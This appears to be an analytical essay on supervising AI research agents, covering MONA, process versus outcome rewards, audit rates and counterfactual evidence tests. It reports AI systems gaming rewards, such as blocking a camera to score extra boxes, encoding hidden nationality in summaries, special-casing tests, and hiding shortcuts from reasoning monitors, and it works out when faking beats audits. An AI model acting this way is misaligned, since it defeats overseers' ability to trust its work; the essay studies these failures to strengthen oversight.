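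In the third setting, a simple simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game once a box went in. When the agent could plan far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in only one. The MONA agent also did well when the overseer's estimates were noisy, as long as it could plan a few steps ahead on its own.

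MONA fails if the overseer's estimate depends on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision and checking the result, the model in training again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Because MONA works only if the overseer ignores outcomes, it is unusually well suited to research whose conclusions nobody can check.

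It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, and an agent could still write a misleading justification for its choice of dialogues. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough to judge accurately.

### What foresight may cost

MONA restricts agents to steps whose value an overseer can see in advance. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote about this kind of supervision before it was called MONA. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he agrees that it solves the narrow problem it addresses, but he expects it to make advanced AI much less capable and doubts that such an AI could get anything significant done.

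One reason is that the overseer may lack context. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Byrnes adds that because the AI optimises only for approval, the overseer must be able not only to recognise a useful proposal but also to pick it out from thousands that look just as good.

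He thinks the problem is worse for steps meant to find something out, because much of that process is hard to explain to anyone else. Research consists largely of such steps. For example, the agent might suspect from dozens of small observations that its probe responds to something other than lying, and want to run an odd-looking test. An overseer who hasn't seen those observations may prefer a more conventional test.

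Byrnes's other example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which expert players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They answer the general objection by arguing that judging a plan is easier than making one, and that an overseer can get help, for example by commissioning a research team. But outside predictors can introduce new problems. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary, they would correctly predict a good result, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the cheating.

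The evidence so far does not settle the disagreement. MONA produced better code in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment because the ordinary reward was flawed, whereas the rules of Go define winning perfectly. Lightman and colleagues found a negative alignment tax in mathematics, where a labeller can judge a step without much context. Byrnes allows that the tax might be zero or negative for current systems. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for those systems, since developers can still catch most cheating by other means.

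For the probe study, the effort of oversight depends mainly on how much the overseer has to know. An execution record would supply some of the missing context but takes time to read. If the overseer has to redo much of the agent's work to judge its next step, the company saves little by using an agent.

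## The objection that rewarding steps rewards ritual

Byrnes's worry that overseers will reject good steps they don't understand is a recent version of an old complaint about judging skilled work by rules. The complaint combines two objections that need different answers. One is that people can perform the visible steps of a method without doing the work that makes those steps valuable (ritual compliance). The other is that the best ideas don't come from steps anyone could have prescribed. A perfectly conscientious agent would avoid ritual compliance but might still never think of testing its probe for obedience.

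### Going through the motions

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 speech to Caltech graduates, the physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known picture of ritual compliance. He described islanders in the South Seas who had seen aeroplanes bring goods during the war and wanted this to happen again. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Everything looked right, but no planes landed. Feynman thought much research in education and psychology was like this.

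Feynman said the missing element was a demanding kind of honesty, which requires researchers to report everything that might invalidate their result, including other possible causes and how they ruled them out. His example is a 1937 experiment by a man named Young, who wanted to teach rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going back to the door where the food had been. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats still recognized the door. They were using the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later researchers ignored these precautions because Young hadn't discovered anything about rats.

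The probe study needs work much like Young's, since a probe that responds to obedience is picking up an unintended cue, as his rats did when they listened to the floor. A grader who asked only whether the agent had controlled for other cues might pass a study that did the equivalent of repainting the doors and stopped before finding the cue that mattered. The honesty Feynman called for can also become a ritual. The models tested in *Tampered ML* excused serious flaws when a proposal disclosed them, so an agent could learn to list its study's weaknesses instead of fixing them.

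In *Mindless Statistics* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a "null ritual" that researchers perform sincerely. A researcher sets up the hypothesis that there is no effect, without stating what their own theory predicts, rejects it if the p-value is below 5%, and then accepts the theory. They do this whatever the question. Gigerenzer reports a survey by Haller and Krauss at German universities in which all of the psychology students accepted at least one of six false statements about what a significant result means, as did about 90% of the working psychologists and 80% of those who taught statistics. The agent could perform the null ritual by showing that its probe's AUROC is significantly above 0.5, but a probe that detects only obedience could pass the same test.

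Rewarding steps can produce ritual in organisations too. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't inspect the work of a hospital or university directly, so they inspect its systems for checking itself. Some organisations respond by producing paperwork for the auditors and carrying on as before. Others change the work to make it easier to audit, which may do more damage. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, make a similar complaint about intelligence agencies, which politicians blame both for threats they miss and for false alarms. They argue that the resulting blame games encourage "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform".

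These accounts show how ritual compliance arises, but not how common it is. Its effect on a grader is easier to work out. In the probability model, 67% of the positive results that the first grader passed were true. If agents learned to perform the visible steps well enough that 60% of unsound studies passed instead of 40%, that share would fall to 63%. If 95% of unsound studies passed because they looked better than the sound ones, it would fall to 59%, slightly lower than if the grader accepted every positive result.

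### Surgical checklists

Surgery is a good place to look for ritual compliance because hospitals record deaths and complications whether or not staff follow the prescribed steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Staff go through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

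*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals, before / after | Ontario, before / after |
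|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. In an editorial published with the study, *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that staff had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report their compliance publicly, and they reported very high rates, but ticking a box is much easier than stopping a busy team to talk. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) describes a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance, although observers found no operation in which the team had completed every item.

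Another explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's hospitals also had lower death rates to begin with, so there was less to improve. Defenders of the checklist are right that the Ontario study could have missed a modest benefit, since its confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But that interval excludes anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

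A randomised trial supports the view that checklists can work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the Ontario result probably reflects both empty compliance and an inflated first estimate of the checklist's benefit. Nobody can tell how much each contributed from the hospitals' own reports of compliance. A company that rewarded its agent for ticking "tested other explanations" would be in a similar position to Ontario, but would have no patient outcomes to reveal the problem.

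### Effort moves to the tasks that earn reward

An agent that performs every rewarded step properly may still neglect steps that earn nothing. Holmström's informativeness principle, which favours using every informative signal, concerned a worker with one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

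In the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a rate α for measured performance. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate is closer to zero.

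Suppose the agent with the probe divides its time between documented checks, which a grader can count, and a search for explanations that nobody has listed. Let its cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The last term means that the agent does some of both tasks without a reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume teachers do. The agent stops adding time to a task when another hour would cost more than it earns. The first rows of the table show what happens when the company pays 3 for each hour of checks. The last rows use a different cost, ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂ − 2(t₁ + t₂), in which time spent on one task makes the other easier. An hour of checks is worth 1 to the company and an hour of search is worth 3.

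| | Hours of checks | Hours of search | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete, no reward | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tasks compete, checks rewarded | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Tasks help each other, no reward | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tasks help each other, checks rewarded | 8 | 6 | 26 |

When the tasks compete, the reward makes the agent work longer and produce less. The formula gives a best rate of 1 − 3 × ½, or −0.5, so the company should slightly discourage the checks even though they are useful. Rewarding the checks is clearly worthwhile when the tasks help each other, as might happen if building a test for obedience brought other explanations to mind. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how the tasks interact, which developers could learn by varying the reward and counting the new explanations the agent tests.

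Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a home renovation. The owner can offer a bonus for finishing on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the work is worthless. The builder cares only about total hours, not how they are divided, so any bonus for speed moves all of their attention to it. On a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to work up to a point and divides the hours as the owner wishes. The fixed wage is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk, which makes this result more relevant to AI agents than the informativeness principle.

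An agent has no wage, so the closest equivalent is to take an agent trained on other tasks, ask it to study the probe, and never train it on the grade. The company would then rely on the agent's general tendency to follow instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. The company could train one agent on the checks and ask another to look for other explanations. The two would need separate weights, because otherwise training on the checks would change both.

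### Ideas that no procedure supplies

The second objection would apply even if graders could measure every step perfectly. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Polanyi thought that scientists recognise promising problems in a similar way, and that students learn to do so by working alongside someone who already can. If so, a rubric contains only the part of research skill that experts can put into words.

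This objection is stronger against written rubrics than against graders trained on examples. Such a grader can learn from thousands of expert judgments without anyone stating the rule behind them. But people would find it hard to tell whether the grader had learned the experts' skill or just their preferences.

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have broken every rule of method at some point and that science advanced because they did. His main example is Galileo, who defended the Earth's motion against what looked like good evidence. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, although one might expect a moving Earth to leave it behind. Galileo also relied on a telescope before anyone had an adequate theory of why its view of the sky should be trusted. A grader applying the accepted standards of the time might well have failed him. Feyerabend's evidence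 is selective, though, because historians pay much more attention to rule-breakers who turned out to be right than to those who turned out to be wrong.

The usual answer to both philosophers is Hans Reichenbach's distinction, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), between how someone finds an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. How he thought of it didn't matter to other chemists, who accepted the ring because it explained how many different compounds they could make from benzene. Similarly, the agent may suspect obedience for any reason or none, and a grader only has to judge the test that distinguishes obedience from truth.

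This works well for judging a finished study, but less well when the judgment is a training reward. A process reward may cover the search itself, as Kargupta and colleagues' reward for exploration did. A developer can exclude the search by scoring only what happens after the agent writes its plan, but the reward still influences which ideas the agent pursues. Suppose a conventional comparison of probes reliably scores 0.8. A hunch scores 0.9 if the agent can turn it into a clean test, which happens half the time, and 0.3 if it can't. The hunch averages 0.6, so training favours the conventional study, even if the company would much prefer to learn about a new flaw.

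Rewarding sound tests regardless of their result doesn't solve this, because many hunches fail before there is any test to grade. The company could pay more for hunches that succeed, but in this example it would have to pay at least 1.3 to make the hunch as attractive as the comparison. It would also have to recognise which discoveries deserve the higher payment, so it would be judging conclusions again, which process rewards were meant to avoid.

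How the agent searched also affects how well its result is justified, since a probe that passed only after a hundred pilots needs a fresh test. Graders therefore need to see the search without rewarding the agent for making it look a certain way.

Reichenbach's distinction also leaves part of Feyerabend's argument unanswered. Galileo's opponents disputed whether telescopic observations counted as evidence, which is a question about justification. Similarly, someone may find a new kind of evidence about deception that no existing rubric covers. Developers can revise the rubric, but only after someone accepts evidence that would not have counted under the old one.

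### Being watched can make an agent conform

An agent that wants to appear competent may search differently when watched, even if the search isn't scored. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who has private information and cares only about how able an employer believes them to be. In this model, the employer always benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's action, but can lose from seeing the action itself.

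Prat's worked example translates easily to probes. Suppose half of all probes are flawed, and an agent has to decide whether to discard one. Half of the agents are able. An able agent always recognises a flawed probe but can only guess about a good one, while other agents always guess. If every agent followed its own evidence, and the company later learned the truth, these would be the chances that an agent was able:

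| Decision | The probe was flawed | The probe was good |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Keep it | 0 | 1/2 |

Discarding the probe never looks worse than keeping it, and sometimes looks better, so every agent discards its probe whatever its evidence. The company then gets the right decision only half the time and learns nothing about which agents are able. If the company saw only whether the decision was right, it would put the probability that an agent was able at 3/5 after a right decision and 2/5 after a wrong one. Agents would then do best by following their evidence, and 5/8 of decisions would be right.

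This is compatible with the informativeness principle, under which extra information never hurts, because the principle assumes a different kind of reward. Holmström's employer commits to a pay formula in advance, while Prat's agent is rewarded according to the impression the employer forms. A developer can also commit to a formula, but a grader that gives an overall mark for how competent the work looks will recreate Prat's problem. A grader that checks whether particular test dialogues were in the training data should cause less of it.

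The problem gets worse when consequences are hard to observe. Prat proves that the less often the employer learns the consequences, the less it can afford to watch the actions, because only the fear of being wrong deters conformity. Working this out for the example, and assuming that the company's chances of seeing the decision and learning the truth are independent, gives these limits:

| Chance that the company learns the truth | Highest chance of seeing the decision at which agents still follow their evidence |
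|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The last row applies to a company that wants to know whether a model will deceive its users once deployed. Keeping decisions secret wouldn't help there, because an agent nobody can assess has no reason to be right either.

The conformity in the example depends on able agents being better at recognising flawed probes but no better at recognising good ones. If they were also right about good probes at least 75% of the time, every agent would follow its evidence even when the company saw both the decision and the truth. The company could also prevent conformity by examining the agent's evidence along with its decision, since the agent can only pretend about what the company can't see. An execution record supplies much of that evidence.

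Feynman describes similar conformity among physicists. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually to the correct value instead of jumping to it. Researchers who got a figure well above Millikan's looked for mistakes and found reasons to discard it, while those who got a figure closer to his looked less hard. Looking for mistakes is good practice, so a grader who checked whether each researcher had done it would have missed the bias, which came from when they chose to look.

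Prat offers some evidence from one American study, in which pension funds performed worse than mutual funds even though professional investors monitored the pension funds closely and discussed strategy with their managers. This is consistent with the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

### Judging written reasoning

A large forecasting experiment gives better evidence, because it randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied more than a thousand people in a ten-month tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants gave probabilities, explained them in writing and could update them at any time. Some were accountable for accuracy, some for how well their explanations followed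 guidelines for good forecasting, some for both, and some for neither.

Most earlier experiments had favoured process accountability. But they were usually short, and they used stable tasks for which the researchers already knew the best method. Chang and colleagues expected guidelines to help people at first by preventing common errors, but to hinder them later by discouraging them from trying other strategies.

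Over the tournament, forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew with time. In one analysis, the process group's error on a rescaled Brier score was 0.098 higher than the accuracy group's, with a standard error of 0.021. The error of the group held accountable for both was only 0.037 higher, which is not clearly different from the accuracy group's. In the same analysis, people who used more of the recommended concepts in their explanations were more accurate. So the guidelines seem to have been good, but judging people by them still produced worse forecasts than judging them by results.

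That result weakens the case for process rewards, but it doesn't settle the matter for research that nobody can check. The forecasters who did best received feedback on their accuracy, which the company with the probe can't provide, so its choice is between process accountability and none. Accountable forecasters as a whole outperformed unaccountable ones, though this average includes the groups judged on accuracy. Process accountability also led people to share knowledge that made other forecasters more accurate, an advantage that matters in research. Different guidelines might have done better, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who dislikes the result can blame the ones they used.

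AI developers have less experience with this, but one accident suggests that judging a model's written reasoning can also lead the model to leave some of its reasoning unwritten. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning at Google. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over a small training run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

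The company with the probe therefore has a reason to let graders read the agent's written reasoning but not let their opinion of it affect the reward. If the company penalised the agent for writing that it had dropped the test requests that set off the probe, the agent might keep dropping them and stop writing about it.

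## Testing whether a method was followed in substance

An agent can learn to leave its real reasons out of what it writes, so the company with the probe needs tests that don't depend on the agent's account. It can change the evidence, test its graders on questions with known answers, plant flaws, audit some runs in depth, and reward correct results wherever it can check them.

### Changing the evidence

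A grader who reads one execution record can't tell whether the agent's conclusion depended on its evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves this by showing that, for any agent's run, a different agent could have done exactly the same on those data but would have given the same answer even if the data had supported the opposite one. Both agents would leave the same record, so a grader has to give them the same score. Telling them apart requires changing the data and running the agent again.

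Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of each question's data, then recomputed a simple statistic on every file to confirm that the change had worked.

| Version | What the researchers changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The order of cells and genes, and the donors' names | Give the same answer |
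| Withdrawn | They removed the evidence for the correct answer | Change its answer or report that the data can't settle the question |
| Reversed | They altered the data to support another option | Switch to that option |

Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent answers correctly on the original data and also responds properly to the second and third changes:

EGA = P[a = k, and (a_w ≠ a or the agent reports that the data can't decide), and a_r = k′]

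Here a, a_w and a_r are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, k is the correct answer, and k′ is the answer that the reversed data support.

One question is which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a tendon. The answer is PECAM1. The withdrawn version omits this gene, and the reversed version swaps its values with those of another gene, PAX7. All 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only five changed their answer to match the swap, and only three of those five also reported that the withdrawn data couldn't settle the question. EGA on this question is therefore 3/16, or 19%. In the withdrawn version, Claude Opus 5.5 identified PECAM1 as missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

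Across all 18 questions, three Claude models had an accuracy of 95% and an EGA of 41%. They answered 83% correctly without any data. The least accurate model, Haiku 4.5, had the highest EGA (56%), partly because it sometimes changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that the evidence was missing. Under a stricter definition, which requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent tested scored between 17% and 28%.

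The agents were mostly able to do the analysis. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. With the real names, the models' prior knowledge of the genes had apparently outweighed the data.

A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict textbook biology, so a fair grader would accept a reasoned rejection of the data. Few agents gave one, though one agent concluded that a gene's column was mislabelled, which was close to the truth because the researchers had moved its values. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time.

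In the probe study, the company could swap the probe's readings on true and false answers in the control test that separates obedience from truth. A probe that had passed the test would then appear to track obedience. If the agent still reports that its probe detects lying, it ran the test without letting the result affect its conclusion. Ríos-García and colleagues found from records that agents often leave evidence unused, but a swap also shows whether the agent would have ignored evidence that should have changed its conclusion.

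The test has several limits:

- Someone has to know what the altered data support. Only 22 of the 193 questions in the benchmark that Zhang and Li used could be settled by a single statistic, and they had to drop four of those.
- The agent may notice the alteration. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.
- Graders can fail the test too. An AI judge that had the original answer key preferred a run that followed the reversed data to one that ignored them only 12% of the time. Telling the judge that matching the key was not enough raised this to 83%.
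- An agent can follow its evidence faithfully when the evidence is poor.

Another test keeps the data fixed and changes what the agent believes beforehand. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs analysed the same data over ten rounds. They drifted towards different analyses, then reported results that fit their beliefs better than the average result of their analyses did. The gap appeared even among runs that passed a review for major methodological errors. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that keeping only runs that met its methodological requirements narrowed the gap without closing it. The company could tell one copy of its agent to expect an honest model and another to expect a deceptive one. If their conclusions differ, the method has not constrained them enough, even if each report looks sound.

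Developers can also train agents on altered evidence. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which one model creates altered cases that expose another's reasoning errors. But an agent trained only on such cases might learn to accept whatever the latest file contains, so training should also include cases where the agent should reject the data.

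### Trying out graders on settled questions

To calibrate a grader, the company gives it studies whose conclusions someone already knows to be right or wrong, hides the answers, and records how often the grader is right at each level of confidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such studies. One is work that experts can judge but novices can't, with the experts' verdicts serving as the answers. In the example, people who build probes for a living could mark a set of studies, and the company could check whether its other graders reach the same verdicts with a rubric or an AI assistant. The other source is finished research too recent for its results to be in a model's training data.

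Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) used the second source in *SciPredict*. They asked models and human experts to predict 405 results in physics, chemistry and biology from studies published after March 2025. The models, which are now about a year old, were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated a result. These figures show that two graders with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness, though they don't measure how good graders are, because predicting a result is harder than judging a finished study.

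The company also needs plenty of studies in the set whose conclusions turned out to be wrong. If nearly all the conclusions were correct, a grader that approved everything would look excellent.

Even a well-calibrated grader may do badly on new questions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five current models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when predictions match the results perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 on a task about toxic comments but only 0.39 on one about dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. These were all ordinary prediction tasks in one field, and the researchers found these differences only because they could run every experiment.

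Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The agent learns only how models behave on the existing tests, even though the two tasks look similar. If those tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results well doesn't help the agent design an experiment that does. And to find out whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to judge the agent's experiment correctly, which people couldn't do in the first place.

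Questions with known answers are also a biased sample. Somebody found a way to settle them, which is the most important difference between them and the remaining questions. Using experts' verdicts as answers doesn't solve this problem, because a grader calibrated against experts will look accurate when it shares their mistakes.

Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on settled questions. If there is a 70% chance that this skill carries over to a new question, and the grader would otherwise do no better than a coin toss, its expected accuracy on that question is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. Calibration can establish the 90% but not the 70%. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward: a theory that predicts when skills carry over, and better methods for helping people judge the hard task itself. Neither is yet developed enough to settle whether the grader's skill carries over.

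### Planting flaws in sound studies

The company can also take careful studies, add a known flaw to a copy of each, and count how many flaws its graders find. It should include unaltered copies to count false alarms and vary how obvious the flaws are, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with three levels of severity.

The count can be used to estimate how many real flaws remain, as programmers did for software bugs in the 1970s. Suppose a grader finds 70% of the planted flaws in a batch of probe studies, along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the batch contains about 12/0.7 ≈ 17 real flaws, of which about five remain undetected.

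Real flaws may be much harder to find than planted ones, however. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer that caught more than 70% of the contradictions they planted in papers' main claims. It caught only 26% of the errors that had led to real papers being withdrawn, or 16% when the match had to be exact. If the 12 flaws found in the probe studies were 26% of the total, there would be about 46, with 34 still hidden. Some of the difference between the two detection rates may come from the subject matter, since the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers.

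Deleting something from a study makes a harder test than adding a mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers after finding that a first set was too easy to find. Eleven AI systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The best single system found 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

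The most useful flaw to plant in the probe study is therefore a missing control test. The company could take a study with a test that separates obedience from truth, delete every trace of the test, and see whether graders ask for it. It could also test the agent by mislabelling 30 dialogues before the work begins. If the agent says it checked the labels but found only two of the 30 errors, it probably did not check them properly.

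But people can plant only the flaws they have thought of. Nobody would have planted a revealing file name such as "scheming_test.py" before realising that an agent might make that mistake. Ebadian and colleagues also warn that nobody knows how often each kind of flaw occurs in real research, so we can't use a high score on planted flaws to estimate what share of real studies are sound.

### How often to audit

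A thorough audit might involve rerunning the agent's code, restoring any test requests it dropped and swapping its evidence. The company can't afford to do this for every run, but it can audit a random share and penalise faked work. The share needed depends on what the agent gains by faking.

Let R be the reward for an accepted study and c what an AI agent loses by doing a step honestly instead of faking it. Even an agent that doesn't mind effort can lose points this way, because it could have earned some by spending the time on something else or because an honest control test sometimes gives an unwelcome result. The company audits a share p of runs, and an audit detects faked work with probability d. An agent that fails an audit loses R and a further penalty L.

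- Honest work earns R − c.
- Faked work earns R − p × d × (R + L) on average.

Honest work therefore pays better when

c < p × d × (R + L).

With c = 0.3, d = 0.7 and R = L = 1, the audit rate has to exceed 0.3/(0.7 × 2), or about 21%.

An audit can also wrongly fail honest work. If an audit does so with probability f, honest work has an expected loss of p × f × (R + L), and the condition becomes c < p × (d − f) × (R + L). The table keeps c at 0.3 and R at 1. Its last two rows use the detection and false-alarm rates of the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested.

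| Audit | Penalty L | Share of runs the company must audit |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of faked work | 1 | 21% |
| Catches 70%, with no penalty beyond the lost reward | 0 | 43% |
| Catches 26% | 1 | 58% |
| Catches 10% | 1 | Even 100% is too few |
| With logs and code: catches 78%, wrongly condemns 30% | 1 | 31% |
| With the paper alone: catches 47%, wrongly condemns 44% | 1 | Even 100% is too few |

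The company would probably use planted flaws to estimate d, the chance that an audit catches faking. If its auditors caught 70% of planted flaws but only 26% of real faking, as with Teo and colleagues' reviewer, it would audit 21% of runs when it needed to audit 58%. Training would then favour faking.

A larger penalty cannot easily replace frequent audits, even though a developer can set L to any number. By the formula, auditing 1% of runs would be enough if L were about 42. But the model is trained on sampled attempts, and with so few audits, about 95% of groups of eight faked attempts would contain none that had been caught. The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. GRPO, the algorithm that Goel and colleagues used, rescales the rewards within each group. If seven attempts earn the same reward and one is caught, the caught attempt's advantage is −√7, or about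 −2.6, whether L is 1 or 42.

The agent also must not be able to tell which runs the company will audit. If it can, p is effectively zero for the rest. Audits deter only faking, so they won't change what an honest agent does if it never thinks of obedience. If the auditors haven't thought of it either, d is zero for that flaw and no audit rate helps.

### Rewarding the outcomes that can be checked

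Even when nobody can check a study's main conclusion, some of its smaller claims can be checked. The company can add an outcome reward for these claims to the process reward, so that an agent gets less reward if its steps look good but lead to wrong results.

Suppose the company can check a random share q of results and pays a bonus B for each correct one. Faking a step raises the process reward by g, perhaps because the agent has more time to polish its report, but makes the result less likely to be true by h. Honest work pays better when

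g < q × B × h.

In the probability model, 87% of positive results from sound studies were true, compared with 46% from unsound ones, so the difference, h, is 0.41. If g is 0.2 and the company can check a quarter of the results, the bonus B has to exceed 0.2/(0.25 × 0.41), or about 2. With a smaller bonus, the agent would do better by faking, even though it would sometimes lose the bonus.

Chang and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in which adding accountability for accuracy removed most of the disadvantage of judging people by process. This gives some support for combining the two kinds of accountability, but no comparable experiment has tested the combination on AI agents whose main conclusions nobody can check.

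Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that it is too early for developers to save money by having a model predict outcomes instead of measuring them. Their best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm in 82% of cases, but its R² across all tasks was only 0.49, and every model underestimated the large changes. Predictions this accurate can help developers choose which experiments to run, but using them as a reward would also reward the agent for ideas that the predictor rates highly but that don't work.

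A better approach is to ask the agent, before each stress test, for the probability that its probe will pass. The company could then run the test and reward the agent based on the prediction's Brier score. An agent that had looked only superficially for confusions would tend to be overconfident and lose reward.

All this assumes that the agent can't tell which results the company will check. But checkable claims often look different from uncheckable ones, so an agent could learn to work carefully only on stress tests, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

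### What remains untested in the probe study

The table applies the five checks to the agent's report. The last column lists what each check would need to test the final step, from the probe's readings to the claim that the model will not deceive its users once deployed.

| What the company does | What it can learn | What is missing for the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the probe's readings in the control test | Whether the agent's verdict on its probe depends on the control | An agreed answer to what any given number of alarms implies about deployment |
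| Has graders judge probes with hidden stress-test results | How far to trust the graders' verdicts on probes | Past conclusions about strategic deception that someone knows to be right or wrong |
| Deletes the control test from a sound study | Whether graders notice that it is missing | Agreement on which inferences about deployment are flawed |
| Reruns a random share of studies from the raw data | Whether the agent did what it reported | An auditor who can recognise a wrong inference |
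| Rewards accurate predictions of stress-test results | Whether the agent understands its probe's weaknesses | An outcome |

If the agent passes every check, the company has good reason to believe that the agent really ran its tests, and that the probe avoids the known confusions and raised few alarms on the test requests. The company still doesn't know whether a probe trained on scripted lies would respond to strategic deception, or whether a model that behaves well on test requests will behave the same way with users.

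Graders can still judge how the agent handles this gap. By Zhang and Li's standard, an agent should report when its data don't support any answer. The probe study's data don't settle what the model will do once deployed, so an agent that concludes the model is safe makes the same mistake Opus 5.5 made when it chose the missing gene. Graders can mark the agent down for this without knowing whether the model is honest.

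The agent also needs to be allowed to answer that the data are insufficient. When Zhang and Li added that option, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs where evidence had been withdrawn and never when the data were intact. If the company accepts only "safe" or "unsafe", the agent will choose one even when the data support neither. If the company rewards "insufficient data" every time, the agent may learn to give that answer to every question, so the company should include some questions that can be answered from the data.
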